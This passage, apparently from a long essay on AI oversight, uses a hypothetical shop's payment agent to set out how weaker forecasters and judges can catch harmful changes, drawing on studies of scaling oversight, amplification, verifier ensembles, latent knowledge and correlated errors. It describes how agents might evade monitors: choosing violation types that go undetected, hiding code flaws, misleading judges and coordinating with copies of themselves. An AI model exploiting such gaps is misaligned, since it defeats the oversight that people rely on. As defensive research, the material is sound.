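This lets a very limited forecaster deter a much more capable agent. For the plagiarised novel, the judge could compare the text with only 100 of the million books, picked at random. This takes under two hours and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the copied book. A penalty above 9,999 then makes plagiarism unprofitable for an agent that understands the rule. Saunders suggests that the forecaster could likewise inspect random parts of the agent's memory.

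An agent that learns only from experience may never find out about such a penalty. If it plagiarises 1,000 times during training, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it is never caught and is rewarded every time. Saunders therefore assumes that the agent correctly models how the reward works.

The shop must also avoid overestimating its chance of detection. If it believes the chance is 1 per cent and sets the penalty at 100, but the true chance is 0.1 per cent, each violation still increases the agent's reward by about 0.9 on average. Saunders recommends a cautious, low estimate. But a lower estimate calls for a larger penalty, which makes false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 10,000, wrongly flagging 1 honest change in 10,000 reduces the agent's reward by an average of 1 per change, which could wipe out everything it gains from honest work.

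Uncertainty about the rules also distorts the agent's choices. Saunders imagines an agent that has to write literary criticism and can't check every book for accidental overlap. It may write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many people have already written about Shakespeare. It may also prefer actions whose faults are especially hard to detect.

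### When the penalty doesn't deter

The calculation holds only if *every* forbidden action has some chance of being detected. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful change, and the forecaster always catches one kind and never the others. Its average detection rate is 1 per cent, so a penalty of 100 would be just enough to deter an agent that picked a kind at random. But an agent that knows which kinds go undetected can choose one of those and gain 1 every time. Even a penalty of a billion would not deter it, because it is never caught. Training can lead an agent that knows nothing about the forecaster to the same behaviour, since only the undetected kinds keep earning reward.

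The shop's forecaster is in this position with the duplicate-payment check, because it never sees the program that contains the check. The shop could let it read one other program with each proposal, picked at random after the agent has submitted the change. With 500 programs, the chance of picking the right one is 0.2 per cent, so a penalty above 499 would be enough. The forecaster would still have to recognise the missing check, but that takes far less ability than matching the agent, which cannot foresee which program will be picked.

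If a harm is irreversible, such as leaking a customer database, deterrence has to work before the agent causes it even once, because a penalty can't undo it. An agent that learns by trial and error would cause 100 leaks, on average, before being caught by a check that detects 1 per cent of them. The shop could therefore train it this way only on a copy of its systems with invented customers, and would then have to rely on the agent behaving the same way with real ones. If the agent didn't, the same check used as a veto would let 99 of every 100 leaks through.

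## How capability gaps affect oversight, and what extra computation recovers

A check that misses 99 of every 100 leaks is almost useless as a veto. The shop needs to know what share of harmful changes its forecaster will catch when the agent is more capable than the forecaster, and whether more computation per check can make up for the difference. Experiments have measured both effects, but on shorter and simpler tasks than predicting what a change will do over the next year.

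### Rating the judge and the agent

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies oversight through games between language models, in which a judge tries to catch or stop an agent. The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model has one rating as a judge and another as an agent. An agent rated 400 points above its judge wins about 10 games in 11.

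These ratings measure skill at one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different models. They then fitted a curve that predicts skill at the game from general ability g:

- below a level g₁, the model can't play the game and its skill stays at a minimum
- between g₁ and g₂, its skill rises by α points for each point of general ability
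- above g₂, its skill stays at a maximum

They tested the curve on a simple game in which players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because the opponent can't reach 21 in one move and must leave a number from which the player can. Once models were capable enough to find the best strategy, further ability didn't help. On a question like this, a forecaster that has reached maximum performance loses nothing by being less capable than the agent.

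### The same gap in four games

Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight more closely. In one of them, Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from people and models, more capable judges did better. The debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability, presumably because a more capable model is also better at exposing a false argument. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth set, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

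From the fitted curves, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed if the agent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the judge has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

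These figures are extrapolations, not measured win rates, and they assume a chain of judges with the best possible number of links. Debate looks much safer than it is, because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

The differences between the games show that the size of a capability gap doesn't determine the risk, so no fixed gap will be safe for every task. The slope α can also differ between the two sides. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to the agent's skill at a task but only half a point to the judge's. If the shop upgrades both systems by 400 points, the gap in general ability stays the same, but the judge falls another 200 points behind at the task, and its odds of winning drop to about a third of what they were. On such a task, even a judge that always matches the agent's general ability will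 fall further behind as both improve.

Backdoor Code may not be a task of this kind, although the agents' skill rose steeply with general ability and the judges' skill barely rose. The more capable agents won more often because more of their hidden flaws worked. When a flaw did work, a more capable agent was no more likely to get it past the judge. Even the strongest agents won only about half their games against the weakest judges, so the 10 per cent estimate depends heavily on extending the fitted lines. The models include GPT-4o and others that are now old, and they tried to deceive the judge only because a prompt told them to.

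### Passing trust up a chain

In a chain, a trusted judge oversees a slightly more capable model. If that succeeds, the new model becomes the judge of the next one. Suppose the agent is D points ahead of the first judge in general ability, and that a judge has an advantage of B points in the game over an agent of equal general ability. If α is 1 for both sides, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

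[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − B)/400))]ⁿ

More steps make each one easier, but every step has to succeed. For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Steps | Judge has an 800-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 88% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 78% | Almost 0% |

A chain can therefore make up for a large gap in general ability, but only if the task favours the judge. If it doesn't, adding steps makes failure more likely. The shop could improve its odds by changing the task, for example by giving the forecaster access to every program and requiring the agent to make small changes.

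Engels and colleagues calculated how these chains would perform but never ran one. The formula treats the steps as independent, but a fault that the first judge misses could make every later step less reliable. For example, if the first judge approves a model that secretly tolerates double charging, that model will then decide whether to trust the next model.

### Many calls to a weaker model

A developer can also make a forecaster more capable by giving it more computation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes its basic operation, Amp(M), in which a person answers a question with the help of a model M. The person might split the question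 into parts, put each part to M and combine the answers. The developer then trains M to imitate Amp(M), which makes M a better helper, and repeats the process. Another model can take the person's place.

In one version of the proposal, Amp(M) also oversees M whenever training changes M. The judge is then an *amplified forecaster*, which has more computation than the model it judges, but no single call needs to be more capable than that model.

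A modest model could find that the duplicate-payment check is off without having to understand the whole payment system in any one call. If the shop has 500 programs, the model could read each one in a separate call and report anything that affects repeated charges. Another call could compare the reports with the proposed change.

The answers must also be reliable enough to combine. Suppose a verdict depends on 20 smaller answers and the model gets each right 95 per cent of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36 per cent. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to 86 per cent, but takes 60 calls instead of 20.

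Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks. A forecast of a sugar tax's effects is harder to divide up, because what manufacturers put in their drinks and what people buy depend on each other. A call that considers only one of these will probably get it wrong.

Amplification also costs money. Under Christiano's rule, an overseer that costs 10 times as much to run as the agent must judge fewer than a tenth of the agent's decisions. If the overseer costs k times as much as the agent and judges a share f of its decisions, the total cost is 1 + kf times that of the agent alone. With k = 10, judging a tenth of the decisions doubles the total cost, and judging a hundredth adds 10 per cent.

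This rule works for training rewards if the agent can learn from a small sample of judged decisions. A veto has to cover every action that could do serious harm. If that means checking every action, a judge that uses 10 times as much computation as the agent raises the total to 11 times what the agent uses alone. The shop could screen changes with a forecaster that uses less computation and send only the suspicious ones to the judge, but then an agent with harmful intentions would only need to get past the first forecaster.

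### Combining judges that are often wrong

A developer can also combine several different models. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had a language model produce many answers to each question and used other models to pick one. The gap in the title is the difference between how often at least one of these answers is correct and how often the method picks a correct one. This gap can be large, and with a perfect checker, an 8-billion-parameter model can match a 70-billion-parameter one on two sets of mathematics problems.

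Averaging the checkers' scores gives a poor checker as much influence as a good one. A developer who knows the correct answers to many questions can measure each checker's accuracy and weight its score accordingly. In tests with 33 checkers of 7 to 72 billion parameters, this improved the choice of answers by up to 11.2 percentage points over averaging.

A developer usually doesn't have those answers. The researchers' method, called Weaver, turns every score into a yes or no, discards the worst checkers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It needs correct answers for only about 1 per cent of the questions. In a simplified version, each checker is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the checkers' mistakes are independent. Two checkers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

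ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose three checkers all do better than chance. The first and second agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 58 per cent, and the second and third 56 per cent. Their accuracies must then be 90, 80 and 60 per cent respectively. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that the first checker accepts and the other two reject has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would reject it.

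With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver was right 87.7 per cent of the time on average, close to the 86.7 per cent of o3-mini, an older reasoning model from OpenAI. Llama needed no further training. This is good evidence that a group of unreliable judges can be much better than its members. It is weaker evidence that small judges can oversee a larger agent, because the biggest judges were about the same size as Llama.

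According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, beating a majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per question. To reduce this, they trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7 per cent of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation needed for checking by up to 99.97 per cent. A forecaster that takes a lot of computation to build can therefore take little enough to run that it can judge every decision, at least on questions like those it learned from. This result does not show that the small model could judge an agent's new ideas.

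### Five supervisors in a simulated shop

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested supervision in a setting much like the shop's. Agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. A case may depend on a single document the agent hasn't read, such as a memo that changes promised delivery dates because of a strike.

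A supervisor model reads the agent's work so far and sees each irreversible action before it happens. It isn't told in advance whether the run will fail. It can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. Canale and Soulis restore the simulation to the moment of the replacement and let the agent continue five times with the new action and five times with the old one. The supervisor's score is the increase in the agent's success rate, minus 5 points for interrupting.

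Five supervisors each judged 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success:

| Supervisor | Net score | Tokens per check | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 5,906 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 8,660 | 62 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 1,732 | 61 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 1,766 | 62 | 8 |
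| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 1,008 | 62 | 3 |

The two highest-scoring models also reasoned longest at each check. Their scores are too close to rank them, and Canale and Soulis describe one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as a small model. All five models interrupted nearly every failing run and relatively few successful ones. They differed mostly in whether their interruptions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

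Five models are too few to show that longer reasoning caused the better scores. A related test compared the same model at different settings and found that how much extra computation helps depends on the model. Models saw a complete failed run, knew that it had failed, and chose one action to replace. Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points with about 12 times as much reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol also used about 12 times as much at its highest setting as at its medium one, but gained only 4.5 points, which could be chance.

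GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points in that test but only 30.6 as a live supervisor on the same runs, before subtracting the penalty for interrupting. It was better at explaining a known failure than at preventing one in time. The shop could therefore pick the wrong forecaster if it chose by how well each candidate explained past incidents.

The agents in these tests were small models that made honest mistakes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so when it acted as supervisor, it was mostly correcting runs by copies of itself. That is encouraging for a developer that wants to supervise its agent with a copy that has more time to think, but it doesn't test a weak supervisor of a much stronger agent. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a more capable agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it succeeded so often that none of its failures were consistent enough to use.

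### Helpers that mislead the judge

An amplified forecaster calls a model that the developer has some reason to trust. Letting the agent help the forecaster is riskier, although the agent may know more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this risk in *Confirmation bias*, with people as judges. They asked 192 participants to answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

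Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, participants checked the model's answers through online research, and one group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

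Participants who always agreed with the model would have been right 75 per cent of the time but caught no mistakes. As agents improve, a judge that always defers to them will look more accurate. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether an oversight method does better than deference. They also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people and a model together outperformed either alone. Part of that success probably came from people knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

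Recchia and colleagues also describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI adviser argued for one answer, whether right or wrong. The more capable the adviser, the more often judges agreed with it, and the less accurate they became. In Debate, a second model argues the opposite case, and the shop could likewise have one argue against each change before the forecaster reads the agent's case for it. This would fail if the two models cooperated to deceive the forecaster, which Engels and colleagues didn't test. AI judges may also have different weaknesses from people, so the size of the effect in these human studies doesn't show how easily an agent could mislead the shop's forecaster.

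### Mistakes that every copy makes

Repeating a check removes only the mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. In the earlier example, asking each of the 20 questions three times raised the chance of getting all 20 answers correct from 36 to 86 per cent. If the same mistakes occurred in all three attempts, the chance would stay at 36 per cent.

Shared mistakes can also distort estimates of accuracy that are based on agreement. Suppose three checkers are each right 80 per cent of the time but always make the same mistakes. They agree on every case, so the simplified version of Weaver's calculation would rate all three as 100 per cent accurate.

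Models more often share only some of their mistakes. In *ReplayRCA*, GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failed runs twice and chose the same step to correct in 74 per cent of them. Two different models chose the same step 62 per cent of the time on average. If a developer could always pick the best of the 13 models' corrections, the agent would succeed in 72.3 per cent of continuations, compared with 55.8 per cent for the best single model. This suggests that the models have complementary strengths, although a developer would not know in advance which correction to pick. Five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

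For numerical forecasts, one can calculate the limit. If n forecasts have errors of the same size and each pair has a correlation of r, the typical error of their average, as a fraction of a single forecast's error, is

√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.5, four forecasts reduce the typical error by 21 per cent and a hundred reduce it by 29 per cent. Even an unlimited number would barely improve on that. Once the shop has a few forecasts, it will gain more from a forecaster with different information than from more copies of the same one.

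### Forecasts a year ahead

None of these studies measured long-range forecasts. In Debate and the tests of Weaver, the correct answer already existed when the judge gave its verdict. Canale and Soulis could restore their simulation and see within minutes whether a correction worked. The shop could run a similar test on a copy of its payment system, using planted faults and agents of different abilities, to see how well a forecaster predicts double charging. The results would show how much a capability gap reduces accuracy on this task, which the shop can't infer from the estimates for Mafia or Wargames.

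The shop can't do this for a change that might drive customers away over the next year. It can't restart the year with a different decision, and by the time it has enough results to weight its forecasters, it may have replaced them all.

More computation can still help with the parts of a long-range forecast that depend on existing facts. An amplified forecaster could read the contract with the bank, every past complaint and each program that handles refunds. It might find a rule that a stronger model would miss in a quick reading. But if the bank hasn't yet decided how it will treat repeated charges next year, more computation won't find the answer in those records.

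## Sharing weights or training between agent and forecaster

The shop's records don't contain all the information its agent has. The agent may have learned in training how banks treat repeated charges, which would be stored in its weights. While writing the retry rule, it may also have detected that the duplicate-payment check was off. That information may appear only in its activations, the numbers the network computes while working on a particular task.

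A forecaster with access to the agent's weights might learn what the agent knows without being as capable as the agent. But it may also inherit the agent's mistakes, and perhaps its aims.

### What the two systems could share

A developer could show the agent's activations to the forecaster, or build a single network with two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that forecasts their consequences. Go programs such as KataGo use the second design, with one network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. The developer could also train two models together from start to finish, or query the trained agent and use its choices to infer its predictions about how the world will behave.

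| What the developer does | What the forecaster gains | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Shows it the agent's activations | What the agent is computing as it writes a change | The meaning of the numbers, and knowledge the agent isn't using at that moment |
| Gives one network both outputs | Everything the agent has learned to recognise | A reason to report it |
| Trains both models together | How the agent came by its knowledge | A reason to report it |
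| Extracts a world model from the agent's choices | The chances of outcomes that matter to the agent's goals | Rare outcomes, and anything the questions don't mention |

Forecasting from an agent's activations is less reliable if the agent's reward depends on the forecast. Training would then reinforce activations that lead to a favourable forecast, whether or not the action is harmful. Using the forecasts only to veto actions, and never to train the agent, reduces this risk.

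The "practical" version of universality in Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* combines several of these options. Its forecaster shares the agent's weights throughout training, can see the agent's activations, and can look up individual training examples. Suppose the agent has learned that one bank approves late charges at the end of the month. A forecaster that can search the training records can check whether this rule fits them. If it does, the forecaster has the same reason to trust the rule as the agent does.

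Sharing throughout training also matters because an agent can work something out once and later act on it without repeating the reasoning. If it discovered early in training that a certain kind of change escapes review, further training might turn that discovery into a preference for such changes. The finished agent's activations might then contain no trace of that reasoning.

Christiano separates the question of whether the method would work if training found the best possible forecaster from the question of whether shared weights, or tools for reading a network, are enough to get close to that with real training. His doubts about the practical version concern the second question.

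### Knowing something without reporting it

A forecaster can have the agent's knowledge and still give a misleading forecast. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano et al., 2021) sets out this problem. Its main example, as described in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023), is a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief will steal a diamond from a vault and put a screen in front of the camera, the model may predict the same picture as if the diamond will stay where it is. The model may well have to represent the theft internally to predict the picture correctly, but its output doesn't show the theft. This internal understanding of the real situation is the model's *latent knowledge*.

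The shop would have the same problem if its forecaster learned to predict entries in the complaints log. If the agent proposed a change that charged customers twice and stopped the log from recording complaints, the forecaster would correctly predict an empty log.

To fix this, the shop could train the forecaster to answer the question "Will customers pay twice?", but the only answers it has to train on are its engineers' verdicts on past changes. Suppose the engineers judged 10,000 changes and were wrong about ten. A forecaster that correctly works out the consequences and reports them would be marked wrong on those ten, while one that predicts the engineers' verdicts would be scored as making no errors. Training therefore slightly favours the second forecaster, which will mislead the shop whenever a change would fool the engineers.

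Making the forecaster more capable doesn't solve this, because it will also get better at predicting the engineers. Sharing weights doesn't solve it either. It gives the forecaster more knowledge, but the shop still has to find a way to reward it for reporting that knowledge.

Hubinger and colleagues agree that anyone who plans directly with such a predictor probably needs access to its latent knowledge. They look instead for uses that are safe without that access, such as predicting what a trustworthy researcher would write. Those uses don't help a shop find out whether its customers will really pay twice.

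Bengio and colleagues claim a partial solution for their Scientist AI. When their forecaster reasons at length, it has to state its reasons in ordinary language, give each a probability and base its answer on them. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, which makes it harder for the forecaster to give a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion. They acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs it can't put into words, but argue that their safety theorem doesn't depend on solving the whole problem.

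### How well a model predicts itself

Shared weights might be especially useful when the outcome depends on what the agent does next. If the agent asks for write access to a customer database, a forecaster built from the same network may be better at predicting how the agent will use that access.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They described a prompt to a model and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character or whether it would favour the option that makes more money. They then ran the prompt separately and compared. After fine-tuning each model on about 30,000 such questions about itself, they trained a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. On types of task that neither had seen in training, the results were:

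| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was more capable than Llama but predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More data didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's predictions hardly improved after 10,000 examples. This is some evidence that a forecaster can gain more from being the same model as the agent than from being more capable in general.

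The model's self-predictions also changed when its behaviour did. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, which altered its behaviour but gave it no new facts about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. A forecasting output built into the agent's network might similarly keep up with some changes in the agent without separate retraining.

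However, the models succeeded only on very short answers, whereas an agent using a database may take thousands of steps. The models did no better than guessing the most common result when asked how long their response would be, or whether a film review they wrote would be positive. They also lost their advantage in predicting themselves on a question closer to oversight, whether a model would give in to pressure such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time.

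Other researchers have questioned whether these models have any special access to themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models with nearly identical ones, because a difference in training data alone could make two models harder for each other to predict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that a model has no advantage in predicting itself beyond what one would expect from its being most similar to itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model must report on itself more reliably than any method an outsider could use with no more computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed.

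The shop doesn't need to decide whether this counts as introspection. If similarity explains the advantage, a separate copy of the agent's model should predict the agent about as well as a forecasting output on the agent's own network. The shop could then train the copy as a forecaster without exposing it to the agent's later rewards.

But an agent may also be able to predict a forecaster built from the same model. It could then propose a harmful change because it expects the forecaster to let it through. Binder and colleagues warn that models that can predict themselves might coordinate with other copies without communicating. They tested whether training models to predict themselves made them better at coordinating with themselves and found no clear improvement, but those models were much weaker than current ones.

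### Training the two in alternation

Two systems can also share training without sharing weights. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek alternated between training a prover, which writes mathematical proofs, and a verifier, which judges them. A fixed judge catches a smaller share of mistakes as the agent improves, and alternating can help with this. When the prover starts making subtler mistakes, the developer can train the verifier on them, then use the improved verifier to train the prover.

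The method depends on finding out which proofs are wrong. A mathematical proof contains what one needs to check it, so enough careful work can settle whether it is correct the same day. The shop could similarly find flaws in code by testing each change on a copy of its systems. But it would have to wait a month to learn how many customers paid twice, and a government would have to wait ten years to learn how a sugar tax affected obesity. An agent trained every week would have gone through more than 500 further rounds of training by then.

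### Extracting a world model from the agent

The last option in the table takes its knowledge from the agent's choices instead of its reports. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. It also shows how to recover that knowledge from the agent's choices of action for different goals alone.

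Suppose someone wants to know how often a resent charge makes a customer pay twice. They tell the agent to resend 100 charges, and its first action must commit it to either "at most k double payments" or "more than k". The agent succeeds if the result matches its choice. If the true chance is 3 per cent, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 2, because that succeeds about 58 per cent of the time. When k is 3, it will choose "at most k", which succeeds about 65 per cent of the time. The switch at k = 3 shows that the agent puts the chance at about 3 per cent, even if it has never stated that estimate.

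The accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Let n be the largest number of successive sub-goals it can handle, which the paper calls goal depth. Let δ be its failure rate, meaning that for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some outcome of an action and P̂ is the extracted estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

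For an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the largest possible errors, in percentage points, are:

| True probability | 51 sub-goals | 5,001 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 0.07 |

Depth matters more than reliability. Raising the failure rate from 10 to 90 per cent triples the largest error, but increasing the depth about ninefold offsets this. So an agent that often fails must still know a great deal about the world if it can sometimes carry out very long plans about as well as the theorem requires.

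Richens and colleagues observe that people worry about agents becoming capable faster than anyone can build good models of the world to check them with. Extracting the model from the agent would ease this worry, because a more capable agent would supply a better model, so the forecaster would improve along with the agent.

The extracted model is least reliable for rare harms. For an outcome with a probability of 0.1 per cent, an error of 0.7 percentage points is almost seven times the true value, so the model could omit the outcome. Richens and colleagues confirm that an imperfect agent need not learn about rare events. An agent that hasn't learned about a harm can still cause it by accident, although it can't knowingly exploit it.

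The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules don't change and that every state can be reached from every other. Irreversible harm violates the last assumption, since no series of actions makes a leaked database secret again. The agent must also try to achieve the goals it is given. The theorem would not cover an agent that recognised the questions and deliberately chose badly, and the estimates could then be wrong by any amount.

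The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can behave perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. This suggests a conflict with MONA, which trains the agent one step at a time. An agent trained that way may have less need to learn a model of the distant future, so the shop may have less to extract from it. The agent could still learn something about later effects from the forecaster's approval.

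*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can only partly observe their environment and to agents that choose at random. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below 50 per cent, because an agent could toss a coin between the two options in every question and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though its choices would contain no information.

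Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents handled deeper goals. The payment system is far larger, since thirty yes-or-no settings alone give more than a billion states, and somebody has to decide which settings to include. If they leave out the duplicate-payment check, the extracted model will average over the cases where the check is on and those where it is off.

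### When both overlook the same harm

Suppose the agent misses harm in 4 per cent of its actions and the forecaster misses harm in 5 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, both miss the harm in 0.2 per cent of actions (0.04 × 0.05), or 20 in every 10,000. If the forecaster misses every harm the agent misses, both miss it in 4 per cent of actions, or 400 in every 10,000, although each system is as accurate as before.

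Sharing might also make the forecaster more accurate, but the gain would have to be large to offset the misses it shares with the agent. If sharing cut the forecaster's misses from 5 to 1 per cent, and the agent also missed every harm the forecaster missed, both would miss 100 harms in 10,000 actions. The shared forecaster would have to miss no more than 0.2 per cent to do as well as the independent one.

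Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Two independent models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would both be right 64 per cent of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 per cent of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

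Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate when the same questions were multiple-choice (51 against 41 per cent). Across all the judges, similarity and score remained correlated (0.35 to 0.65) after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A forecaster built from the agent's own weights would be about as similar to the agent as a judge can be.

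Using a different model for the forecaster reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. For a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model, the figure was 97 per cent.

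These findings count against parity as well as against sharing. If the shop replaces a weak forecaster with one that matches its agent, it will get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will probably be mistakes the agent also makes. But the evidence is indirect. It comes mostly from multiple-choice questions, some of which have a wrong option that would tempt anyone, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the judges' bias.

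Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges, so the ten gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. If the errors of the shop's agent and its forecaster were equally correlated, both would overlook the harm in about 1.1 per cent of actions, more than five times the rate for independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, with language models repeating nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

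Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. When the shop tests a forecaster on planted faults, it could also count the faults that the agent and the forecaster both miss. It could then choose the forecaster with the fewest shared misses, even if another is slightly more accurate overall.

Differences between the two systems are also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters that were already trained on the task. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and they gained more on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes. So a small forecaster may be able to correct a larger agent because it has learned different things, and it would have less to correct if the two shared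 everything from the beginning.

### Harms the agent foresees and harms it overlooks

The calculation with 4 and 5 per cent covers harms that the agent overlooks. An agent may also propose a change that it knows to be harmful, and the forecaster then needs the agent's knowledge more than it needs independence. Suppose that, besides the 400 harms it overlooks in 10,000 actions, the agent knowingly proposes 100 harmful changes that it expects a separate forecaster to miss. The worst cases are then:

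| Forecaster | Overlooked harms that pass | Foreseen harms that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with independent errors | 20 | 100 |
| Shared, and reports what it knows | 400 | 0 |
| Shared, and doesn't report what it knows | 400 | 100 |

Sharing is useful only if the forecaster reports honestly, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves open how to ensure that. Even then, sharing is better than using an independent forecaster only if the harms the agent foresees are common or serious enough to outweigh the additional accidents. The shop might accept several hundred more small billing errors to stop one deliberate leak of its database. It could also run both kinds of forecaster and block a change if either predicts harm. In the table's worst case, an honest shared forecaster and an independent one would together let through only 20 harms, but the shop would also lose every good change that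 either wrongly rejected.

### A forecaster that must not learn from its own effects

Bengio and colleagues take the opposite approach to joint training by forbidding *on-policy training* of the forecaster, or training it on the results of its own deployed outputs. They forbid this because a forecast can become accurate by changing what happens.

Suppose the shop tries several versions of its forecaster and keeps the one whose forecasts prove most accurate. One version predicts that a change will bring many complaints. Because of this forecast, the support staff email customers to ask whether anything went wrong, and many complain. The forecast was right only because the shop acted on it. If the shop keeps choosing forecasters this way, it will end up with one whose forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling, even though nobody asked for that and the forecaster started with no goal.

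The ban therefore covers more than rewards. Developers also may not add the results of deployed forecasts to the current training run's data, or choose between saved versions of the forecaster by how well they performed after release. The forecaster may still predict the effects of its own outputs. Developers may also record what happened as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for a later training run, since the earlier version gains nothing from influencing that run.

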